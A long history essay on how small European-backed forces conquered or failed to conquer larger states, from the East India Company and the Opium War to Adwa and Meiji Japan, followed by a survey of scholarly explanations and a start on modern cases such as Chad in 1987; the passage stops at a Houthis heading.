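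The Company's earlier record makes it plausible that Pitt's Act helped it gain allies. It had cheated Amir Chand, abandoned Haidar after the treaty of 1769 and repudiated the agreement at Wadgaon, and in 1780 its neighbours united against it. After the Act, two of them, the Marathas and the Nizam, fought on its side against Tipu. But Tipu had also fought both of them in the mid-1780s, which gave them fresh reasons to fear him. Walt's theory that states balance against the nearest threat would predict the same alliance even without the Act. Because the Act and Tipu's wars came in the same decade, comparing 1780 with 1790 cannot show how much each contributed to the alliance.

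In an intermediate version of their paper, Oak and Swamy (2010) accepted military strength and mutual distrust as correct explanations and argued only that they were incomplete. This seems the most defensible form of the argument. Tirthankar Roy gives distrust a larger role, arguing in a book reviewed in Open Magazine that many Indians wanted the British to secure power because they did not trust other Indians.

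The restraint that Oak and Swamy describe did not last. According to *History Of Tipu Sultan*, Tipu warned the Marathas and the Nizam about British intentions and tried to form a confederacy. Richard Wellesley, Arthur's elder brother, became governor-general in 1798 and soon proved him right. That year the Nizam dismissed his French-trained troops and accepted Company ones. In 1799 the Company attacked Seringapatam again with the Nizam's help, killed Tipu and installed what Collins, in *Imperial expansionism Mysore 1798–99*, calls a puppet regime. Trusting the Company may have been sensible in 1790, but by the time the Company became dangerous, Mysore could no longer help against it.

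The Marathas then fought one another. In 1802 Yashwant Rao Holkar, ruler of Indore, defeated the Peshwa and Sindhia at Poona. The Peshwa fled to the British and accepted their troops in return for being restored to his throne. Sindhia and the ruler of Nagpur went to war with the Company in 1803, but Holkar did not join them. He fought the Company in 1804, after they had made peace.

In November 1817 the Peshwa attacked the British near Poona and lost. The ruler of Nagpur was defeated three weeks later, and Holkar's army in December. Sindhia had signed a treaty and stayed out. The Company had more than 100,000 men in the field, and its enemies again fought it separately. By the summer of 1818 the Peshwa was living on a Company pension, and no combination of the remaining Indian states could have defeated the Company.

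## Steamships, machine guns and the states that resisted them, 1839–1905

In 1839, two decades after defeating the last Maratha armies, the East India Company bought an iron steamship from John Laird's yard on the Mersey. Asian powers had copied Portuguese cannon and the Company's drilled infantry, but a steamship was much harder to copy because it required machine tools, trained engineers and plenty of good iron. The gap between Europe and most of its opponents was therefore wider than in 1500 and harder to close.

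*Imperialism and War Technology* summarises an influential 1979 account of this gap by the historian Daniel Headrick. He argued that Europeans conquered so much territory so fast in the nineteenth century because they had new means as well as motives: steamboats that could go up rivers, medicine that kept their crews alive in the tropics, and rapid-firing guns.

### The Nemesis in China

Britain went to war with China in 1839 after a Chinese official, Lin Zexu, destroyed the opium that British merchants were smuggling into Canton. According to MIT Visualizing Cultures, the first large British force arrived in June 1840 with about 4,000 fighting men. Reinforcements later brought the total to about 12,000.

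Large sailing warships needed deep water and a favourable wind, so they could threaten a coast but seldom the cities upriver. The Company's new steamship, the Nemesis, needed neither. Hall and Bernard, in *Narrative of the Voyages and Services of the Nemesis*, describe a flat-bottomed ship 184 feet long that needed only six feet of water fully loaded. The crew could lower two sliding keels at sea and raise them in the shallows. Iron walls divided the hull into seven watertight compartments, so a single hole would not sink it. It carried two 32-pounder guns on pivots, several smaller guns, a rocket launcher and about ninety men.

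The Nemesis first fought on 7 January 1841, when the British attacked the forts at Chuanbi, below Canton. It landed Indian troops, then moved close inshore and shelled the upper fort, which fell within 25 minutes. About fifteen Chinese war junks lay nearby in roughly five feet of water, too shallow for the larger British ships. The Nemesis got within range, and its first rocket blew up a large junk. Hall was the ship's captain, so his book may exaggerate its importance, but its shallow hull was clearly an advantage.

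Steamers also towed the big sailing warships into range against wind and tide. In the summer of 1842 a fleet with ten steamers entered the Yangtze, and on 21 July the British took Zhenjiang, 150 miles from the sea. The Grand Canal, which carried grain north to Beijing, crossed the river there. The emperor agreed to negotiate, and in August his envoys signed a treaty that opened five ports, gave Britain Hong Kong and promised a large indemnity.

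China had far more people than the British could send, yet at Zhenjiang about 7,000 attackers faced fewer than 3,000 defenders. The river let the British mass their force at one point while the emperor's soldiers were spread across the country. The Chinese side was also divided. In May 1841 villagers near Canton raised a militia of about 10,000 and surrounded some Indian troops whose muskets misfired in the rain. Senior Chinese officials feared that the main British army would attack, so they sent the militia home.

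A report to the British government in 1847 counted 69 British dead in combat and estimated 18,000 to 20,000 Chinese casualties, including wounded. The count of British dead may be too low, since a naval surgeon heard that about 200 had died at Zhenjiang alone. Disease was much more dangerous to the British than the Chinese army was. British hospitals recorded 448 deaths in the second half of 1840.

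The Company owned the Nemesis, but the ship's three senior officers came from the Royal Navy, and it fought as part of a British fleet that had sixteen warships and 540 guns in 1840. The Victorian Web is therefore misleading when it describes the war as the defeat of China's naval forces by "a mere commercial firm." Britain also did not try to rule China, whose emperors kept their throne until 1912.

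### Quinine on the Niger

Steamers were of little use in Africa until their crews could survive the voyage. *The White Man's Grave* estimates that 30 to 70 per cent of Europeans who arrived on the West African coast in the later eighteenth century died within a year, mostly of malaria and yellow fever. *Science on the Niger* (Gillin, 2018) reports that about 77 per cent of the white soldiers stationed in West Africa in the 1820s died there.

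In 1841 the British government sent three iron steamers up the Niger to promote commerce and Christianity and suppress the slave trade. Many doctors thought foul air caused fever, so the ships had elaborate machinery to purify it. Fever broke out anyway and ended the expedition.

Naval surgeons already used quinine, an extract of cinchona bark, to treat malaria. The British Society for the History of Medicine credits Alexander Bryson with proposing in 1847 that men take it before they fell ill. William Baikie tried this in 1854 on the steamer Pleiad, which went 700 miles up the Niger and 250 miles up the Benue. All twelve Europeans and 54 Africans on board survived, according to Far Outliers' *Quinine’s Role in Exploring Africa* (2019).

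At the coastal death rates, the chance that all twelve Europeans would survive four months was between about 1 and 24 per cent, so luck could explain this one voyage. But fever had made every earlier expedition on the Niger deadly, and later experience confirmed that quinine prevents malaria.

Gillin criticises Headrick for writing as if conquest followed automatically once Europeans had a motive and the right technology, and for studying only technologies that worked. The criticism fits Headrick's *The Tools of Empire* (1981) better than his *Power over Peoples* (2010). According to a Connections review of the later book, Headrick by then considered steam, medicine and weapons "necessary but not sufficient", and described many cases where they failed or opponents copied them.

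### Rifles, machine guns and Omdurman

In the 1830s British soldiers carried much the same musket as in 1704, and they usually had to stand to load it through the muzzle. A breech-loading rifle opened at the rear, so a soldier could load it lying down and fire several times as fast. Spiral grooves in the barrel spun the bullet, which made it accurate at several hundred yards. The machine gun that Hiram Maxim invented in 1884 used the recoil from each shot to load the next and could fire about 600 rounds a minute.

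Long-range fire should favour the larger army under Lanchester's square law, but the law applies only when both sides can shoot. Men with spears could do no harm until they had crossed the open ground in front of the guns, and few got that far.

The Mahdist state in Sudan grew out of a religious revolt against Egyptian rule, and its army took Khartoum in 1885. Britain, which by then controlled Egypt, sent an army up the Nile in 1896 under Herbert Kitchener. He advanced for more than two years, bringing supplies by river and by a railway his men built across the desert. On 2 September 1898, near Omdurman, between 35,000 and 50,000 Mahdists attacked his 25,800 men across an open plain. About 12,000 Mahdists died and 13,000 were wounded. Kitchener's army lost 48 dead and 382 wounded.

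Macmillan's *Tools for Empire Building* uses the battle to illustrate the power of the Maxim gun, but Kitchener also had artillery, modern rifles and gunboats. The Mahdists outnumbered his army by at most two to one, so even under the square law, his soldiers needed to be at most four times as effective to match them. More than two-thirds of his soldiers were Egyptian or Sudanese.

The Mahdists made their losses much worse by attacking. *Imperialism and War Technology* names the habit of attacking as a major reason African and Asian armies lost, and notes that opponents who fought as guerrillas were remarkably hard to defeat. The new guns helped defenders most, as European armies discovered when they attacked each other in 1914.

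### Ethiopia and the battle of Adwa

Ethiopia's regional rulers had often fought one another, and foreigners had already profited from this. In 1868 a British expedition marched into the highlands to free hostages and defeated the emperor Tewodros. A northern ruler who wanted the throne supplied the expedition with food and let it pass. The British left, and he became emperor with the help of weapons they had given him.

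Menelik II became emperor in 1889 and signed the Treaty of Wuchale with Italy that year. The Italian text made Ethiopia an Italian protectorate, but the Ethiopian text did not. Menelik repudiated the treaty, and Italy went to war to enforce its version.

By then Menelik had spent years collecting modern weapons. *Imperialism and War Technology* reports that Europeans took great care to keep such weapons from Africans, but in Ethiopia they were competing for influence and trade. Menelik got rifles from French merchants, from Russia, and from Italy while relations were good. The poet Arthur Rimbaud, who had become a trader on the Red Sea, brought him about 2,000 old rifles in 1887. Menelik also bought quick-firing artillery.

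| Battle | European-led force | African force | European-led dead | African dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coatit, January 1895 | 3,883 | 19,000 | 95 | 1,500 |
| Adwa, March 1896 | 14,500–17,800 | 73,000–100,000 | about 6,000 | 3,900–7,000 |
| Omdurman, September 1898 | 25,800 | 35,000–50,000 | 48 | 12,000 |

At Coatit, Ras Mengesha, the ruler of Tigray in northern Ethiopia, fought the Italians without Menelik's main army. More than a third of his men had only swords and spears, and the rest soon ran short of ammunition. Nearly all the soldiers who beat him were Eritreans in Italian service.

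At Adwa, Mengesha fought beside Menelik and the other major regional rulers, some of whom the Italians had hoped would stay away. The Ethiopians again outnumbered their opponents by roughly five to one, so numbers alone cannot explain why they won this time. They had far more rifles and ammunition, and artillery that could return the Italians' fire.

The Italian commander, Oreste Baratieri, also made a serious mistake by sending his brigades forward at night in separate columns, one of which went much too far ahead. The Ethiopians could therefore defeat his army in parts, as a larger force would hope to do under the square law. According to the review in Connections, Headrick treats Ethiopia as a case of overconfident attackers throwing away their advantage. Baratieri was certainly overconfident, but the same mistake would have done him much less harm against an army like Mengesha's at Coatit.

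### Japan from Perry to Tsushima

In July 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the United States Navy arrived near Edo, now Tokyo, with four warships and demanded that Japan open its ports. Japanese officials knew what might happen if they refused, because Chinese accounts of the Opium War had reached Japan. They had no ships that could fight Perry's steamers, and in 1854 they signed a treaty.

Japan was also divided. The shogun, its military ruler, governed through more than 250 domains, many with their own soldiers. British ships bombarded the domain of Satsuma in 1863, and a Western fleet destroyed the coastal guns of another domain, Choshu, the next year. Both domains responded by buying Western weapons. They allied in 1866 and overthrew the shogunate in 1868, in the name of the young emperor Meiji. France had helped train the shogun's army, but the last shogun gave up without asking for French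 troops, and the civil war ended in 1869 before any foreign power could exploit it.

The new government then carried out reforms that Mysore and the Marathas had not had time to make. It abolished the domains in 1871, and in 1873 it introduced conscription and a national land tax payable in money. In 1877 its conscripts defeated a revolt by Satsuma samurai. British officers trained the navy, and French and later German officers trained the army. Japan bought its largest warships abroad while building arsenals, shipyards and a steelworks at home.

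In 1904 Japan attacked Russia, its rival for control of Korea and Manchuria. Russia had about three times as many people, but most of its army was thousands of miles away at the other end of a single-track railway, an example of Boulding's loss-of-strength gradient. The Japanese took the naval base of Port Arthur in January 1905. In May, at Tsushima, they sank or captured nearly all the battleships of a fleet that had sailed from the Baltic. Japan was running out of money and trained soldiers, but Russia faced revolution at home and made peace in September.

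Japan needed foreign help to fight Russia. British yards had built all six battleships it had when the war began, and investors in London and New York lent it much of the money for the war. Its 1902 alliance with Britain discouraged France from joining Russia.

### Unity, sellers and time

Ethiopia and Japan both had governments that could make regional rulers or domains fight on the same side. Both could buy modern weapons because the great powers competed to sell them. They also had time. Menelik collected rifles for more than ten years before Adwa. Japan had 15 years between Perry's arrival and the new government, then 36 more before it fought Russia. Japan owed some of that time to luck, since Britain and France were fighting in China in the late 1850s and the United States was in a civil war from 1861.

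Other states had some of these advantages and still lost. The Mahdists had a central government and thirteen years between capturing Khartoum and their defeat at Omdurman, but Egypt and Britain controlled their main routes to foreign arms sellers. China had half a century after the Opium War and bought modern battleships from Germany, yet Japan defeated it in 1894–95. China's northern fleet did most of the naval fighting, with little help from the other regional fleets.

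These comparisons suggest that unity, arms sellers and time mattered, but they cannot show that the three were sufficient. Ethiopia also had highlands that gunboats could not reach, and it fought Italy, the weakest of the European great powers, in a war that Britain might have won.

### Small expeditions with great powers behind them

Kitchener's army and the British force in China were small compared with the countries they entered, but the world's leading industrial power supplied their ships, guns and replacements. Their victories are good evidence that a few thousand soldiers with far better technology can beat much larger numbers, but weak evidence that an independent group of the same size could do so.

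Cecil Rhodes's British South Africa Company came closer to being a small actor. In 1893 about 700 of its volunteers, with a few Maxim guns, defeated the Ndebele kingdom in what is now Zimbabwe. But the company had a royal charter and bought its guns from British industry. When the Ndebele and their Shona neighbours revolted in 1896, it needed British troops to suppress the revolt.

A great power can also survive a defeat that would finish a small actor. More than half of Baratieri's army was dead or captured after Adwa. Italy recognised Ethiopia's independence but kept its colony in Eritrea, and it invaded again in 1935. At Amba Aradam in February 1936, 70,000 Italians with 280 field guns and 170 aircraft fought 80,000 Ethiopians with 18 field guns. About 6,000 Ethiopians died, while Italian casualties were about 800. Menelik had bought the weapons of the 1890s, but Ethiopia had not built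 the industry to make the weapons that replaced them.

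## How scholars explained these conquests, 1988–2021

Since the 1980s, historians and political scientists have disagreed about how much weapons contributed to European conquests. Most have focused on the centuries before steamships and machine guns. European states had no industrial lead then, yet by Hoffman's count they had conquered about 35 per cent of the globe by 1800.

### The military revolution thesis

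The historian Michael Roberts argued in 1955 that a revolution in warfare had transformed European states in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. Geoffrey Parker's *The Military Revolution* (1988) extended the argument to the rest of the world.

The thesis begins with the bastioned fortresses that European engineers designed to resist cannon. Besiegers needed far more men to take a town fortified in this way. In the summary Kinkel (2019) gives in a review of J. C. Sharman's *Empires of the Weak*, rulers between 1450 and 1750 then had to field ever larger and better-trained armies, which required growing bureaucracies to manage them. Infantry also learned the countermarch, in which the front rank fired and then walked to the rear to reload while the next rank stepped forward.

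Andrade (2016), in *Garbage In, Garbage Out*, describes how Parker connected these changes to conquest overseas. Parker attributed European expansion to a combination of technology, tactics, organisation, logistics, statecraft and fortification. He thought Europeans had developed this combination because their states were unusually warlike for three centuries.

Parker's argument implies that Europeans conquered other continents with the methods they used against each other, but only some did. Portuguese fleets won with heavy guns, and the small French force at the Adyar in 1746 won with volleys and bayonets. Cortés and Pizarro, however, had few guns and no large bodies of drilled infantry, and the Portuguese built their first bastions in Asia decades after their main conquests.

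### Thompson on targets and allies

In the *Journal of World History* (1999), the political scientist William R. Thompson disputed what he called the military superiority thesis. He examined five cases from the fifteenth to the eighteenth centuries, ranging from Mexico and Peru to south-east Asia, and concluded that the thesis gave too much weight to weapons. He thought three other factors mattered at least as much: how vulnerable the target was, whether the Europeans needed allies and could find them, and a world economy that increasingly favoured Europe.

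Thompson still thought weapons were important at sea. He suggested that naval superiority may have mattered most in getting the Portuguese, Dutch and English to the coasts of Africa and Asia and helping them survive there. This fits Albuquerque's record, since he won where ships could support him and failed at Calicut and Aden, where his men had to fight without that support.

Thompson also held that each of these factors depended partly on the others. That is plausible, but it makes it hard to tell which factor's absence would have stopped a conquest. The case of Chile partly answers this, since steel, horses and some allies were not enough there without a central government to capture.

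### Hoffman's tournament

The economic historian Philip Hoffman accepted that Europeans led in what he called the gunpowder technology, meaning firearms, artillery, fortifications and armed ships. But he doubted that frequent war alone explained their lead. By his figures, China was at war with foreign enemies 56 per cent of the time between 1500 and 1799, slightly more than France or England. Eighteenth-century India also had constant wars and a busy market in weapons and mercenaries, yet its rulers took most of their military innovations from Europe.

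Hoffman therefore built a model in which two rulers decide whether to fight for a prize worth P, which might be territory, trade or glory. The loser gets nothing. A ruler who decides to fight pays a fixed cost, b, to set up an army, a navy and a tax system. He then chooses how many units of resources to spend on the war, z₁ for the first ruler and z₂ for the second. Each unit costs the first ruler c₁ and the second c₂. These costs are political, such as tax revolts and resistance from nobles, and c₁ is no higher than c₂.

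A ruler's chance of winning equals his share of the total resources spent. If both fight, the first ruler can expect to gain

P × z₁/(z₁ + z₂) − c₁z₁ − b.

Each extra unit adds less to his chance of winning than the one before, so he stops spending when another unit would cost as much as it is worth. The second ruler reasons in the same way. Together they spend P/(c₁ + c₂), and the first ruler wins with probability c₂/(c₁ + c₂). Putting these values into the second ruler's expected gain leaves him with

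P × [c₁/(c₁ + c₂)]² − b.

He fights only if this is at least zero, which means that war requires

P ≥ b(1 + c₂/c₁)².

Otherwise he stays out, and if the prize is worth more than the fixed cost, the first ruler takes it without a battle. The table gives three hypothetical cases, each with a fixed cost of 10.

| Prize | Political costs | Smallest prize that brings war | Result | Total spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
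| 100 | 1 and 1 | 40 | War | 50 |
| 100 | 1 and 3 | 160 | No war | 0 |
| 50 | 2 and 2 | 40 | War | 12.5 |

With equal costs of 1, each ruler spends 25 and has an even chance of winning 100. After paying his costs, he can expect to gain 15. With costs of 1 and 3, the second ruler would win only a quarter of the time and would lose 3.75 on average, so he does not fight. In the last case, the prize is smaller and resources cost more, but the rulers are evenly matched and still go to war, though they spend much less.

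In the model, spending matters because armies learn by fighting. Each unit of resources a ruler spends gives him one chance at an innovation of random quality, like one throw of a die with many faces. The best throw by either side becomes the new standard, which the next pair of rulers can copy before they fight. The best result will probably be higher with 50 throws than with 12. Without war there are no throws, so military technology does not improve.

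The knowledge of the time also limited how far a weapon could be improved. Mounted archery dated from about 800 BC and had little room left for improvement, whereas guns in 1500 had plenty. A region could therefore keep improving its guns only if its rulers fought often, spent heavily, used guns as their main weapon and could easily copy one another's innovations. Hoffman argued that only Western Europe met all four conditions throughout the early modern period.

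Japan met these conditions for a time, and by Hoffman's account its armies discovered volley fire about twenty years before Europeans did. Then the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603, unified the country. They had no rival at home, and a foreign war would have required a large navy with a very high fixed cost, so war stopped and guns stopped improving.

Hoffman found that China was at war 56 per cent of the time, but only 3 per cent if wars against nomads are excluded. Nomads had no cities to besiege and could ride away from infantry and cannon. Chinese rulers therefore fought them mainly with mounted archers, so these wars did nothing to improve Chinese guns.

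India fits the last row of the table. Its new states fought constantly but struggled to get tax revenue out of local hands, and quarrels over succession made a victor less likely to enjoy what he had won. Hoffman used the same reasoning to explain the East India Company's success. The Company could tax Bengal and borrow through its own financial system, so it had lower political costs than its rivals and could put more resources into war.

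Hoffman offered some evidence beyond the histories of individual countries. In 1776 central government taxes came to about 180 grams of silver per person in England and 61 in France, while all taxes in China came to at most 8 grams per person. He took low taxes in wartime as a sign of high political costs. But China had about 259 million people, so it may still have collected more in total than either country. European weapons also became more productive. The English navy's firepower for a given amount of ship and crew rose by 0.4 per cent a year between 1588 and 1680, when productivity in most industries grew by 0.1 per cent or less. A French infantryman's effective rate of fire rose at least sixfold between 1600 and 1750.

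Thompson's evidence on the Ottomans is weaker. They lost 7 of 23 wars (30 per cent) between 1500 and 1699 and 5 of 9 (56 per cent) in the following century. With so few wars, chance alone would produce an increase at least that large about 9 per cent of the time. In the same journal issue as Thompson's article, Jonathan Grant argued that the Ottomans did not decline as arms producers, because they had been third-tier producers since the fifteenth century and remained so. Both could be right, since a state can keep the same rank and still fall further behind the leaders.

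Hoffman also explained why rivals were slow to catch up. In the eighteenth century a Swiss cannon founder perfected a way of boring barrels out of solid metal, which made guns more accurate. When Spain hired him to bring the process from France, he had to take a whole group of skilled workers with him and obtained the right to punish any who quit. Moving a technique to India or China would have been much harder.

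The model explains why Europeans had an edge better than it explains how a few hundred of them used it. In the model, a ruler's chance of winning depends on his share of the resources, so Pizarro's 168 men would have had almost no chance against the Inca empire. Hoffman treated alliances as one more way to mobilise resources, which would let him count Cortés's allies as resources that Spain could mobilise very easily. But then most of the explanation for the conquest of Mexico lies in why those allies were so easy to mobilise, which the model takes as given.

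Hoffman attributed the conquests themselves to ships that could carry cannon across oceans and fortresses that a small force could defend. *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* (Hoffman, 2015) expanded the argument. According to The Montreal Review's *Why Did Europe Conquer the World*, he now gave well-funded, well-armed private ventures the main role in turning military superiority into dominance. These ventures could use guns that much larger states had developed at great expense in their wars with each other. If Hoffman is right, a small actor can gain a military advantage without paying for the competition that produces it.

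### Andrade's Chinese evidence

Andrade attacked the part of Hoffman's argument that concerns China. He pointed out that Europeans held 35 per cent of the globe in 1800, but most of this was in the Americas, where disease played a vital part. Elsewhere, Europeans had colonised and kept only Siberia and parts of South and South-east Asia. He added that Parker had been much more cautious than Hoffman about claiming European technological superiority over Asians.

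Hoffman's figure of 3 per cent leaves out wars against rebels and pirates, which Andrade thinks were among China's most important. The wars in which one dynasty replaced another lasted decades and led to rapid improvements in guns. Andrade also disputes the idea that guns were useless against nomads, since Chinese armies used them successfully against mounted enemies from the fourteenth century on. Chinese officials designed shorter guns that soldiers could fire faster and even use on horseback. In the south, where enemies fought on foot, musketeers drilled in formation much as Europeans did. The general Qi Jiguang described the countermarch in 1560, about forty years before the date usually given for it in Europe.

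China's size did not keep new weapons from spreading either. After capturing Portuguese guns in 1522, officials sent them 1,500 miles north to Beijing, where workshops were making similar ones by the next year. Hoffman had argued that guns cost more in China than in Europe. Andrade found that Hoffman had based this claim on two prices from a single northern source, written during a war when guns were scarce.

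Andrade describes a cycle of advances and pauses. China led or matched Europe in gunpowder weapons from the 1300s to the late 1600s, apart from a lag between about 1470 and 1520. It fell seriously behind only between about 1760 and 1839, when the Qing dynasty had few wars to fight. He concludes that frequent war may explain innovation without Hoffman's extra conditions.

These criticisms badly damage Hoffman's account of China, particularly his claim that it had little use for guns. But the pattern Andrade describes supports the model's central idea, that weapons improve during wars and stagnate in long periods of peace. On costs, he disputes the price of guns but not the tax figures. India remains the test of whether war is enough to improve weapons. Andrade thinks Hoffman is probably wrong that eighteenth-century India innovated little, and Mysore's iron-cased rockets are one example that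 supports him, but he admits that historians need to do much more research there.

Economic historians were more sympathetic. Eloranta (2016), reviewing Hoffman's book, found its argument about Chinese stagnation quite convincing and called the book a classic. His main reservation was that Hoffman neglected how rulers paid for wars. The Dutch and British could borrow from their own merchants at low interest, which Eloranta considered a huge advantage by the end of the eighteenth century. The East India Company's history supports his view that credit was important, although the company borrowed mostly in India.

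### Sharman on small expeditions

Sharman (2018), in *Myths of military revolution*, went further than Thompson or Andrade and argued that the defining features of Europe's military revolution were absent from European expeditions to Asia, Africa and the Americas. European states fought one another with huge armies of musketeers and pikemen, while small bands of semi-private adventurers did most of the fighting overseas.

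The Asian Review of Books' *Empires of the Weak*, a review of Sharman's 2019 book, reports his most useful comparison, which is with North Africa. Portugal and the Habsburgs, the dynasty that ruled Spain and Austria, sent large numbers of men there at enormous expense and gained very little. If European methods had caused European conquest, North Africa should have been among the easiest targets, since it was close to home and received the most troops.

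Sharman argues that Europeans were able to expand before the Industrial Revolution because they were good at winning local support and allies and, more importantly, because they deferred to powerful Asian and African states. The East India Company, for example, apologized to the Mughal emperor in 1690. Sharman accuses other writers of stringing together victories from Cortés and da Gama to Plassey and the nineteenth century to create a false story of four centuries of Western dominance.

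Deference explains how the Company survived in India long enough to become powerful, but it cannot explain Plassey or the Portuguese capture of Malacca. Sharman's argument therefore explains survival much better than overthrow or rule, and it is most convincing for Asia before about 1750. He treats the Americas as an exception because of disease, but stresses that even there Europeans took decades or centuries to gain real control.

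Ships are also a problem for Sharman's argument. He accepts that Europeans had better-armed ones but denies that this changed the strategic balance. He is probably right about the great land empires, since Portuguese fleets never threatened the Mughals' survival. But the Portuguese could not have held forts such as Diu and Chaul without supply by sea.

Sharman also argues that non-European states often became easier to conquer when they copied European armies, and that those that fought irregularly were harder to defeat. The Mapuche and the Maratha horsemen at Wadgaon fit his argument, and so does the defeat of Sindhia's drilled infantry at Assaye. But Japan and Ethiopia won by adopting European weapons. Copying was dangerous mainly for rulers who could not pay for it or who depended on foreign officers.

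### Ties to local elites

Sharman accepts that the Industrial Revolution eventually gave Europeans a large technological advantage. MacDonald notes that the armies of the European great powers controlled 40 per cent of the world's territory by the First World War. But in *Networks of Domination* (2014), he denies that military or technological superiority explains even the conquests of the nineteenth century. He argues that European states succeeded most where they could recruit local collaborators and exploit divisions among the elites of the society they were attacking.

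In his response to reviewers, published by H-Diplo/ISSF, MacDonald acknowledged that many factors shaped colonial conquest but maintained that the most important was the pattern of ties between would-be conquerors and local elites before the conquest. In Bengal, for example, the Company had traded for decades before 1757, so it already knew the bankers, merchants and officials who joined the plot against Siraj ud-Daula. At Adwa, by contrast, Ethiopia's main regional rulers fought for Menelik.

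Cortés made his most important alliance within months of landing, which shows that an invader can sometimes do without earlier ties. He falls outside the period MacDonald studied, but his case suggests that divisions among local states mattered more than how long the invader had known those states.

Cause and effect are also hard to separate. Tirthankar Roy argued that the Company's bankers preferred to lend to a government likely to last, and the same reasoning applies to any local elite. People may form ties with foreigners because they expect them to win, and they may expect that because the foreigners have better weapons. One of the H-Diplo/ISSF reviewers also objected that MacDonald's diagrams show a relationship only as present or absent, though a banker who makes a small loan takes much less risk than a general who changes sides.

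### Has balancing prevented domination?

These scholars mostly asked what the conquerors did, while political scientists were testing whether threatened states usually combine. Waltz had claimed that such states restore a balance of power "through all centuries we can contemplate" (quoted in Oxford University Press, 2019). Most of his evidence came from Europe, where balancing had defeated repeated bids for lasting domination.

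*The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007) collects eight studies of other times and places, including Assyria and its neighbours, Greece and Persia, the rise of Rome, ancient India, China before its unification, the Americas between 1400 and 1800, and East Asia between 1300 and 1900. Wohlforth and colleagues also published the work as an article that year.

The editors counted an alliance against a troublesome neighbour as balancing only if it aimed to stop a state that might dominate the whole system. For each case, they asked whether the system stayed balanced and, if not, whether states at least tried to balance by forming alliances, building up their own strength or copying the leading power. Evidence of such attempts could still support the theory, because balancing might be common even if it often failed.

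The answer to the first question was usually no, and in case after case one state came to dominate the others. Kaufman and colleagues describe several reasons why balancing may be slow or fail. States may be tempted to leave balancing to others, as Hui found in China. When several states are trying to dominate at once, it can be hard to know which is the most dangerous. A state may also help a stronger but distant power against a weaker neighbor, and discover too late that it has removed the distant power's most important rival. The Marathas and the Nizam did something like this when they helped the Company against Mysore.

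Modern Europe may have stayed balanced partly because new powers kept joining from the edges, above all Russia and the United States. If so, Waltz generalised from an unusual region. In *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory* (Duck of Minerva, 2009), the political scientist Daniel Nexon concluded from this and three other books that the evidence contradicted the strong forms of the theory. He thought there was a case for a weaker form, which keeps Waltz's account of why states balance but drops his prediction that a balance will result.

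These findings remove one reason to expect small actors to fail, because a coalition of threatened states is evidently not a reliable obstacle. But Assyria, Qin and Rome were all far larger than an expedition of a few hundred men when they came to dominate their rivals. Assyria and Qin were already major states, and Rome, which began as a single city, had absorbed most of Italy before it fought for control of the Mediterranean.

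### What the scholars agree on

None of these scholars claims that weapons alone explain European conquest. Hoffman, who gives them the most weight, accepts that disease helped and that firearms had limits. Parker's critics generally accept that European ships were better armed than most ships they met in Asia, but disagree about how much this mattered. Scholars also widely agree that, outside Siberia, Europeans conquered little of mainland Asia before the mid-eighteenth century, and that disease makes the Americas a special case.

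Part of the remaining disagreement arises because the scholars address different questions. Hoffman could be right about why European guns improved and MacDonald about why Europeans won in the nineteenth century. But Parker and Sharman directly contradict each other, because both are explaining European expansion before 1800.

| Author | What the work tries to explain | Conditions it proposes |
|---|---|---|
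| Parker | European conquests, 1500–1800 | Guns, forts, armed ships and drill, produced by constant war in Europe |
| Thompson | The rise of Western Europe, 1500–1900 | A vulnerable target; available allies; a favourable world economy; superiority at sea |
| Hoffman | Europe's lead in gunpowder weapons | Frequent war; heavy spending; guns as the main weapon; cheap copying among rivals |
| Andrade | Advances and pauses in Chinese weapons | Frequent, intense war |
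| Sharman | European expansion before the Industrial Revolution | Local support and allies; deference to strong states |
| MacDonald | European conquests in the nineteenth century | Earlier ties to local elites; divisions among those elites |
| Kaufman and colleagues | Why one state often comes to dominate the rest | Threatened states that leave the cost to others, misjudge the danger or accept separate bargains |

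## Small forces with modern weapons, 1987–2026

In the nineteenth century, a few thousand soldiers could beat a much larger army if an industrial economy supplied their ships and guns. Poor states and rebel groups can now afford guided missiles and drones that can destroy tanks, ships and aircraft costing many times as much. These weapons might therefore have improved a small force's chances even without an empire's support. Three forces have done well with them, but they achieved quite different things.

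| Force | Main opponents | What it achieved | Outside help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chad, 1987 | Libya | Denial: it drove the Libyan army out of most of northern Chad | French air cover and weapons |
| The Houthis, 2023–26 | Israel, the United States, Saudi Arabia | Survival, and denial: many merchant ships avoid the southern Red Sea | Iranian weapons |
| Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, 2024–26 | The Syrian government | Overthrow, then rule over most of Syria | Turkish-backed factions fought beside it |

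### Chad against Libya, 1987

By 1986 Libyan troops had occupied northern Chad for about three years in support of Chadian rebels. Libya had built an airfield there, at Ouadi Doum, which French jets bombed that February, according to the Los Angeles Times' *French Jets Bomb Rebel Airfield in Chad*. Later that year many of the rebels turned against Libya and joined the government side. According to OnWar, a military history website, this turned a war between Chadian militias with rival foreign sponsors into one between Chad and Libya.

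The Chadian army had about 10,000 soldiers and some 400 Toyota pickup trucks armed with machine guns or anti-tank missiles. It used the trucks much as older armies had used cavalry. In January 1987 it overwhelmed the Libyan garrison at Fada, then destroyed two forces that tried to recapture the town. On 22 March it took the air base at Ouadi Doum from a larger garrison in four hours. The Los Angeles Times' *A Bruise for Libya* reported that the base had the only runway in Chad that could handle Libyan supply planes, so its loss left Libya with no way to feed and arm its troops. The troops withdrew to the Aouzou Strip, a border region that both countries claimed.

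French officials credited Chad's victory to better tactics and to equipment that included European anti-tank missiles. But the Libyan army also had weaknesses, because Muammar Gaddafi feared a coup and had avoided creating a professional officer corps. Chad was also not small in every sense, since it had somewhat more people than Libya, though it was far poorer.

French air cover was also important. In August the Chadians captured the town of Aouzou in an attack France had refused to support. Libya soon retook it, apparently with close-range air strikes, and *Toyota War* calls this the first victory by Libyan ground forces in the whole campaign. The Chadians responded by raiding Maaten es Sarra, an air base inside Libya, and then drove home in the dark. According to Time's *Raiders of the Armed Toyotas*, they claimed to have killed 1,713 Libyans and destroyed 26 aircraft, figures Libya disputed.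 Without French help, the Chadians could still surprise a garrison, but they could not hold a town against bombing. When Gaddafi sent two bombers to attack Chad's capital, French troops shot one down.

### The Houthis and the Red Sea, 2023–2026

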